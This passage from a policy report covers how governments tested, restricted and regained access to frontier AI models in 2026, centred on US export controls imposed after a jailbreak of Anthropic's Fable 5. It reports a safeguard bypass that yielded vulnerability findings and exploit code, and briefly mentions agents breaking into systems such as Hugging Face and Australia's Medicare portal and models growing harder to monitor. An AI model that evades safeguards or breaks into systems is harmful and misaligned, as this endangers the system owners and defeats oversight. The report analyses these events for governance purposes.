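The companies wrote both accounts and chose which weaknesses to describe. NIST (2025) endorsed the posts as evidence of "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to them. Although selective, the accounts contain enough detail to show why this kind of cooperation works. The testers supplied evidence that engineers could reproduce, the companies wanted the repairs as much as the governments did, and nobody had to take a product off the market while the work went on.

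### A request for a slower release

Asking for a delay is harder, because the developer loses sales and its lead over competitors. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported on 26 June 2026 that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. OpenAI agreed, so the model went first to partners the government had approved.

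The export controls on Anthropic's models were still in force when OpenAI agreed to the delay. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased officials. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) suggests this in its description of the controls' effect on the industry. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not consider the process quite optimal. A developer in that position needs to know what will end the delay, so officials who ask for one should name the finding that worries them and say either when the delay will end or what fix would satisfy them.

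A developer that chooses to wait can decide how long. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in late November 2026 and moved early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei attributed the training delay to caution, not to a particular danger. He could set the delay at six weeks because no official had to agree that the safety work was finished.

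### The launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The American and British governments had both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of testing by governments, private organisations and the company's own staff, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak. CEPA, a think tank, later described the model as "reviewed and cleared" by the government. Anthropic's account supports "reviewed" but not "cleared", because it mentions tests and no formal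 approval. At launch, the June executive order was only a week old and its review framework did not yet exist. According to several people cited in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of the report, and Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

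### A private letter and a licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export control, usually sets licence requirements by publishing rules. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular product. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that such letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment, and that BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm guide published by National Law Review calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

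Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he did name a general risk, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic therefore learned what danger concerned the department, but not what evidence linked its models to that danger.

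The letter applied inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco receives controlled source code, for example, the code counts as exported to Canada. The rule doesn't cover releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

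Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for every customer, although Lutnick had not ordered it to withdraw them from Americans. Older models stayed available. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to find every tool that sent requests to it, since a foreign employee's indirect use could also count as an export. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them may have been the people best able to fix the flaw.

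### Is using a model an export?

The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer. The user never gets the weights, the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department's own rules suggest that it does not. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside export control, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

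Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay finds the reply weak, because if laborious copying doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it is hard to see why it would turn a model's answers into one. Another theory, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that individual answers count as technology when they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as hacking software. That theory better supports restricting dangerous answers than banning every answer, and the letter imposed its requirement on the models themselves.

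The provisions Lutnick cited also raise doubts. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his letter covered nearly all foreigners. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology. In a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the law required before he used that provision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later, S&P Global (2026) reports, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

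Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, while the essay in Harvard Law Review calls the department's probable reading a considerable stretch. Both find the legal basis weakest on remote access. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that House members also thought existing law didn't clearly cover it.

BIS has since closed part of the gap for hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule, due to take effect on 19 November, that covers companies headquartered in China and certain other places when they remotely use advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world. The rule does not cover questions put to an American company's model. It also formally rescinds a Biden-era rule that had put model weights on the control list and that BIS had already said it would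 not enforce.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later. A developer can't count on a court to settle such questions in time, so even a letter with doubtful legal backing may achieve its purpose. The controls lasted 18 days, but the threat of penalties began on the first evening, and a leading model loses much of its commercial value in a few weeks.

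### Who regained access on 26 June

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Press accounts differ about who benefited. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a small group of American cybersecurity firms. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026), the first report of the letter, describes more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic spoke of "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

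Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the passage of the letter that lifts the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Together with Semafor's count, this means that more than 100 approved American organisations regained Mythos 5, not all of them cybersecurity firms. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month, so many of them were still waiting for access. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the public regained no access.

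| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls lifted; public access returned on 1 July | Controls lifted; Anthropic still discussing other partners with the government |

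The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials were worried about who could use the technology, since they could vet 100 organisations but not the public. The exception for foreign employees mattered because a bank or software company can't easily keep a tool from some of its security staff because of their nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

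On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. But Anthropic wrote that day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government about returning Mythos 5 to its other partners, at home and abroad. The government therefore still had influence over who could use the model after its formal control ended.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June based the decision on commitments by Anthropic. According to Sobhan, the company agreed to:

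- look for security risks and deal with them before somebody else points them out;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the protocols concern the release of current and future models, so a dispute about one flaw gave officials a say in how the company will release later models.

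Anthropic published a longer list of its own the same day:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards. Its own technical staff will work beside the government's testers.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share its new safeguards so that they can test them. It will also show officials its threat reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order created.
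- It will set up teams for joint research on the government's priorities and provide a "significant" amount of compute for government testing.
- It will help to develop a voluntary standard of security and evaluation for the whole industry.

Some of this continued Anthropic's existing work with CAISI. The promises of staff and compute are valuable to such a small testing body, but the company did not say how much of either it would provide. It also set no minimum period for early access and did not say who decides whether a model "materially" advances the frontier.

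As part of the settlement, Anthropic also repaired the flaw by training a new filter. By Anthropic's measurement, the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupts ordinary users' harmless programming work more often than the old filter did.

### Recklessness or overreaction

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was and about how the company behaved when officials raised it.

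| Question | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass make possible? | It opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | It produced minor findings that other public models could also produce |
| What did officials ask for on 12 June? | That the company fix the flaw or withdraw the model | That it withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the flaw |
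| How did the company respond? | It brushed the concerns aside and said its chief executive could not be reached | It was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |

Most of the public evidence about how serious the flaw was favours Anthropic, but most of it also comes from Anthropic. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and an older, smaller model of its own, and reports that all eight could write the demonstration that had alarmed officials. If that is right, the ban kept foreigners from doing something they could do with a Chinese model. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that an outside security researcher who saw the findings considered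 them ordinary defensive work.

The officials' case is harder to judge because they have published no evidence for it. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Fox Business was told that five companies besides Amazon had found the workaround, which would make the finding harder to dismiss as one team's mistake. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, he replied that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. His answer seems to conflict with the view that Anthropic attributes to CAISI, unless other agencies knew something CAISI did not. Baran also mentions concerns among NSA reviewers.

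Officials may instead have been worried about a link to China. Semafor had reported American concern that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to the country. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats a possible Chinese link as reported but unconfirmed. If that was the real reason, it made sense to vet the users of Mythos 5 but was odd to respond with a better filter on Fable 5.

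Both accounts of the company's behaviour could be largely true. Officials say that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. People close to the company deny that it refused to fix anything, but it may still have declined to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause. A government that has just received a worrying report about a product with a huge number of users has good reason to want it off the market while engineers investigate, and a company that has heard no details has just as good reason to ask for some first. The two sides had only ninety minutes, which was too short to find out who was right.

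Anthropic's political position made the episode look worse. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the letter. Officials therefore saw a company that advocated safety resisting a safety request. The company's supporters thought the administration, which was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, was using the controls to punish it again, and the Defense Secretary's public delight at the controls did not reassure them. But the administration also held back OpenAI's model that month, which suggests that punishing Anthropic was not its only motive.

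Anthropic's strongest argument was that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard applied across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports the factual part of this, since the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If any way around the safeguards justifies a recall, no current model can stay on sale. Officials could answer that they were applying a narrower standard, under which a developer must withdraw a model only if a jailbreak gives the public hacking abilities that it could not get elsewhere. That standard would not halt the industry, but on Anthropic's evidence it would not have required withdrawing Fable 5 either. The government never stated which standard it was applying, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell what to avoid next time.

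### Matching responses to findings in advance

The Commerce Department responded very differently to similar news within a year. In 2025 its testers found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked half the time and could have let a criminal impersonate users. They told OpenAI, which fixed the problem the next working day. In 2026 the department heard of a flaw whose seriousness is still disputed, and the model became unavailable worldwide. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that a flaw in an agent endangers its users, while a hole in the safeguards of a powerful hacking model could endanger everyone else. But no published agreement made that distinction beforehand or specified what the developer could expect.

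The House members' letter to Lutnick contains twelve questions, many of which an agreement could answer before a launch. The members asked whether other public models had the same ability, when the department first told the developer of its concern, whether the developer had a chance to fix the problem, what would justify lifting the restriction, and who would decide.

Anthropic has proposed a way of answering the question about severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

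- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort a person needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily somebody else could find or obtain it.

Developers and their business partners are writing this scale, so a government would want its own testers to do the scoring. It also covers only failures of safeguards, not a finding that the underlying model has become much more capable or that an agent has broken out of a test. But it asks about things that testers can measure. An agreement could use it to connect each kind of finding to a response:

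| Finding | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass yields only what weaker public models can already do | The developer gets the evidence and repairs the flaw while the model stays on sale | Government testers confirm the repair |
| A bypass yields one dangerous ability that no other public model offers | The developer blocks that whole type of request within a day, even if it also blocks harmless ones | A more precise filter passes the same tests |
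| A bypass opens many such abilities | The developer limits the model to trusted partners | Testers can no longer reproduce the bypass |
| Attackers are already using a bypass to do serious damage, or the developer won't act | The government suspends the model and gives written reasons within three days | A named official reviews the suspension each week |

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon report belongs in the top row, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale during the repair. If the officials' account is right, the report belongs in the third row, and Mythos 5 could have stayed with its vetted partners throughout. The parties could have found out which account was right by giving the same tasks to other models, which Anthropic had already begun to do by the evening of 12 June.

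As with biological uplift, small increases in capability could add up even if each finding stays in the top row. The parties could therefore compare each new model with the models on sale at a stated date, and revise that baseline once a year.

A government may be unwilling to limit its options like this, and some dangers won't fit any list. Kessler seemed content with the uncertainty. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June order, and that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. Fear of an unpredictable response can make companies cooperate, and after June both Anthropic and OpenAI did. But the same fear gives allies and customers a reason to look elsewhere. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile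 and says it harms safety efforts abroad.

A testing agreement with CAISI would not by itself restrain BIS, which can send a letter to any company. But both agencies are part of the Commerce Department, so the Commerce Secretary could promise that BIS will send a finding to CAISI and the developer before it issues a letter, except in an emergency as defined in the agreement. The unpublished August framework may contain a similar provision.

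In the settlement of 30 June, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if "circumstances change". Nothing published specifies what the government will do when it receives such a notice, which is the most important question the settlement leaves open. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its own model therefore does not know whether reporting it will bring help or renewed controls, and may be tempted to call the flaw insignificant. An agreement could remove much of that temptation by promising that a flaw the developer reports itself, with evidence and a repair plan, will not lead to a suspension unless the repair fails or attackers are already using the flaw.

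## When several governments want access

Most governments that want to test a frontier model have no leading developer in their own country, so they need a foreign company's agreement and, in practice, its home government's permission. The United States made access harder for foreigners twice in 2026. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and in September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished with them. Britain has relied on voluntary agreements and its reputation for testing well. The European Union has legal powers over any company that sells models in its market.

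### Britain's voluntary agreements

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model without new legislation. Parliamentarians raised the question twice in 2025. In July, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd answered a question about binding regulatory functions by describing the institute's research into cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The institute needs access to models to study all four, and relies on developers to grant it voluntarily.

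That goodwill produced useful results. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and Jackson quotes an Anthropic co-founder saying that the company's work with the American institute would build on that test. In April 2026 the British government warned businesses about Claude Mythos Preview only eight days after Anthropic announced it. The *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) could cite the institute's finding that the model was a substantial advance in offensive hacking. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that very few bodies besides the institute had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch. By then the American export controls had taken Fable 5 off the market.

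### The American request to test first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave it only to organisations in the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time UK AISI had no part in the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee in the House of Commons, that according to Anthropic "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

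De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his argument that the institute can still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence for assessing how well the best models can hack, because rival developers tend to reach similar levels within months. It is weaker for assessing safeguards, which differ between companies. Parliament also had trouble checking what the agreements delivered. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting.

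On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, cites a British official who confirmed the request, but the report describes it as a change of policy. Both descriptions could be accurate if US agencies had always started testing first but had not previously made allies wait for them to finish. The June executive order already puts the US government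 ahead of "other trusted partners", and officials may have counted a foreign testing body as one of those partners.

The White House had a serious reason for going first. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and every additional organisation that holds it could leak it. But Britain and the United States run much of the same software, so Americans often need to fix the same flaws that British testers find early. When AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI and has a longer record of publishing hacking tests, so keeping it out could delay discoveries that would protect American systems.

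The government that tests second can also have very little time. Suppose US agencies receive a model 44 days before its public release, as the June order could allow, and use their full 30 days. British testers would then have two weeks, about enough for one evaluation. If the developer released the model as soon as the American review ended, the British testers would have no time. Letting both governments test at the same time would avoid this, provided the British agreed to keep flaws in American systems confidential while they were being fixed.

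### How Britain regained access

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain had access again by 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is Google's model, but the American request had reportedly concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that Narayan did not name all the models under evaluation, so it was unclear from his statement whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

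NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. In his speech, he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Few other states could count on that kind of help. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

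Later results show that the institute was again testing very recent models, at least from OpenAI. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed "Zero Energy", a simulated attack on the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the simulation took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help.

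The models ran without their usual safeguards on a network with no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that either model could defeat a well-defended company. It also doesn't show the upper limit of their ability, because they completed the whole test. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and plans to test other companies' models. It will also need harder tests, which may take months to build. The Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). The money can pay for better tests, but it doesn't give the institute a right to access the models.

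### What the European Union can demand

The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer and evaluate its model through an interface or the source code. It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

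So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first "Simple request for information" on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The office has also set up a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market. All the companies had replied by November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

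On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins by their agents. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers must by law report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had sent reports. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admits that the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. This limits what a government can learn by demanding information from them.

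Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the inquiries in October as an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, published the same day, reported only requests for information, with no breach found and no sanction. Virkkunen's account supports Hardwareluxx's version, because in November she still described an investigation as a possible next step. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to go further, starting with evaluations and moving, if necessary, to removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute, test results and similar matters, since the strictest duties now depend on what companies declare about themselves.

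It is unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although not tests under real-world conditions. Because of this exemption, some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to the summer's break-ins. A Commission official told reporters that it doesn't apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. OpenAI could reply that it never intended to sell the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A court may have to settle the point. Until one does, the Commission has a strong claim to examine models on sale in Europe, but its claim to examine them before release, when UK AISI usually gets them, is doubtful.

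### How Europe's cybersecurity agency got Mythos

The EU sought access to Mythos mainly by persuasion. In May 2026, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked Virkkunen to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument over the type and scope of that access, which the American export controls complicated.

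On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews headlined its report *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Anthropic had already released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, nine days before the confirmation. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much sooner, about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

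| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, first announced 7 April | Before release | Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, launched 1 September | Not before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, launched 3 September | Before release | About a week after launch |

Britain had no legal power but got two of these three models before the EU did. This is weak evidence against legal powers, because the EU's came into force only in August, after most of the delay over Mythos, and are held by the AI Office rather than ENISA. UK AISI also had an experienced testing team and had worked with Anthropic since 2024, which made it easier to deal with and more useful to the company.

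There is also little evidence that the new powers got ENISA access to Mythos 5. Article 55 of the AI Act sets out developers' duties and doesn't give ENISA a right to inspect models, although Clubic calls the handover one of the article's first practical uses. The Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission has not said whether political pressure made a difference. The approaching deadline may still have encouraged Anthropic to agree.

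European law could also conflict with American law. Suppose the Commission orders a developer to provide a model for evaluation, while the US government requires a licence before any foreigner may use it. The developer would have to obtain the licence, break one of the two laws, or stop selling the model in Europe. If it stopped selling there, European customers would lose the model, but an attacker elsewhere could still use it against a European hospital. The EU's market is large enough to make a developer press the US government for the licence. A small country with the same law would have much less influence, because a developer could more easily give up its customers.

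### Other countries and shared testing

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to UK AISI, often with British help. Setting up an institute doesn't by itself give a government access to a model, and neither do OpenAI's cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Germany. A government can use such a partnership to find and repair flaws in its own systems without gaining the right to test the company's next model. Countries outside these arrangements face the same dangers, as Australia found when an AI agent entered its Medicare portal.

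Allies can pool their work in several ways, and sharing tests needs the least permission. Several national institutes, and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere, already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software. Two governments that run the same test with the same settings can compare their results directly. A small country could also write tests on subjects it knows well, such as its own language or the control systems in its power stations, and give them to an ally that has access to the model.

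Sharing results is harder, because the developer's contract may forbid it and officials may have classified the findings. The United States and Britain agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and in 2025 both tested Anthropic's filters. Two governments can therefore work on one company's product, but these two already had agreements with the company. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He did not say whether this would include results from unreleased models, which British officials could probably share only with the developer's consent.

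An ally that relies on Britain's access is also affected when that access stops. A country that got its test results from UK AISI would have lost them whenever developers withheld a model from the institute in September, and might not have known why. Before joining such an arrangement, a government should ask which models its partner can test, whether the partner may pass on the findings, and how soon it would hear that access had stopped.

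### Choosing between the routes

A state without a leading developer can use more than one of these routes, and each fails in a different way.

| Route | What it yields | How fast | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement with a developer | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Before release, if the home government allows it | The company or its home government can stop it overnight |
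| Market law | Documents, incident reports, and the power to evaluate models and fine developers | Weeks or months, and mostly after release | Legislators can weaken it, a court can narrow it, or the developer can leave the market |
| Shared testing with allies | Common tests, more expertise, and results that the partner may pass on | As fast as the partner gets access and permission to share | The partner loses its access or stops sharing |
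| Another state's published results | A general warning at no cost, but nothing about the reader's own systems | Eight days for the British warning about Mythos; almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's launch for Zero Energy | The other state stops publishing, as CAISI has |

Of these options, a voluntary agreement is best for early warning, while a market law is best for making a developer answer questions after something goes wrong. Britain could add a law to its agreements, but some developers might then share less and wait for formal demands. A narrow law could limit that risk by requiring access only for models already on sale in Britain and leaving earlier testing voluntary.

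Open models are another source of evidence that no foreign government can easily withdraw, because testers can keep their own copies. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between about August and November 2026. ENISA waited five months for Mythos, so by then it might have learned nearly as much about raw hacking ability from a good programme of open-model testing. But such testing can reveal a dangerous capability only once attackers can also download the model, and it provides no evidence about a closed model's safeguards.

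Some governments also want to become less dependent. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies and for more work with allies, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). The government says it is investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI capabilities, including £1.1 billion through a plan for AI hardware. The investment could give Britain something that developers need, such as specialised chips, but it is unlikely to produce a rival to the leading American developers, which can raise far more from investors.

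An agreement with a foreign developer can reduce the damage when the developer's home government intervenes, though it can't bind that government. The developer could promise to notify the testing body within a day of any request to withhold a model, to apply at once for any licence it needs, and to hand over its own test results in the meantime if the law allows. It could also guarantee access on the day of public release if earlier testing is impossible.

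The rest has to come from a deal between the two governments. Britain could, for example, ask the United States to limit any wait to ten days, and in return promise to report every serious flaw it finds to CAISI and keep the details secret until American agencies have fixed their systems. That would address the reason the White House gave in September. If American officials still refused, Britain would learn that they had another reason for keeping the models in the United States.

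## How the arrangements widen and harden

Lawyers and officials often expect voluntary access to grow gradually into regulation. Levi and colleagues thought the June order's framework could become the basis for more federal oversight, and in September 2026 six companies accepted in writing that it might make sense to turn their safety promises into law. This expectation affects negotiations even if it is wrong, because it may lead developers to resist small concessions for fear of the next one and officials to accept weak promises in the hope of strengthening them later.

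Since 2024 the American arrangements have widened to cover more companies, dangers and duties. The legal force behind them has fluctuated rather than steadily hardened, rising in 2023, falling in 2025, and rising again for 18 days in June 2026.

### Five kinds of growth

An arrangement can grow in several ways, and growth in one doesn't imply growth in the others.

| Kind of growth | Cases for | Cases against |
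|---|---|---|
| More developers | Two companies had US testing agreements in August 2024 and five in May 2026; six signed the White House accord in September 2026 | Seven companies made the promises of July 2023, and three of them did not sign the accord |
| More capabilities | A cyber threshold in June 2026; monitoring for biological and chemical threats in September; talks about cryptography in December | The 2023 order, revoked in January 2025, already covered biology, hacking and self-replication |
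| Earlier access | Testing before release from 2024; rulings on models under development from June 2026; outside evaluators inside two companies by November | The planned review period shrank from 90 days to 30 in spring 2026, and the outside evaluators don't work for a government |
| More duties beyond access | Anthropic's promises of staff, compute and notices in June 2026; auditors and board committees in September; deadlines in December | The federal duty to report test results ended in January 2025, and the testing terms for data centres on federal land ended that July |
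| More legal force | A federal reporting duty in October 2023; California's SB 53 in September 2025; a licence requirement in June 2026; EU enforcement powers in August 2026 | President Trump revoked the reporting duty; Commerce lifted the licence requirement after 18 days; the June order and the September accord are voluntary |

The counts of developers come from different kinds of document, so they can't be read as a single upward trend. Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft made the 2023 promises but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not part of the first group. Meta made the promises and signed the accord, but the White House was still pressing it to submit models for review three months before it signed.

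The events of 2023 most closely fit the claim that these arrangements harden in steps. The seven companies voluntarily promised security testing on 21 July, and about three months later, on 30 October, President Biden signed the order that legally required developers to report their test results. That requirement lasted less than 15 months because the next president could revoke the order by signing another.

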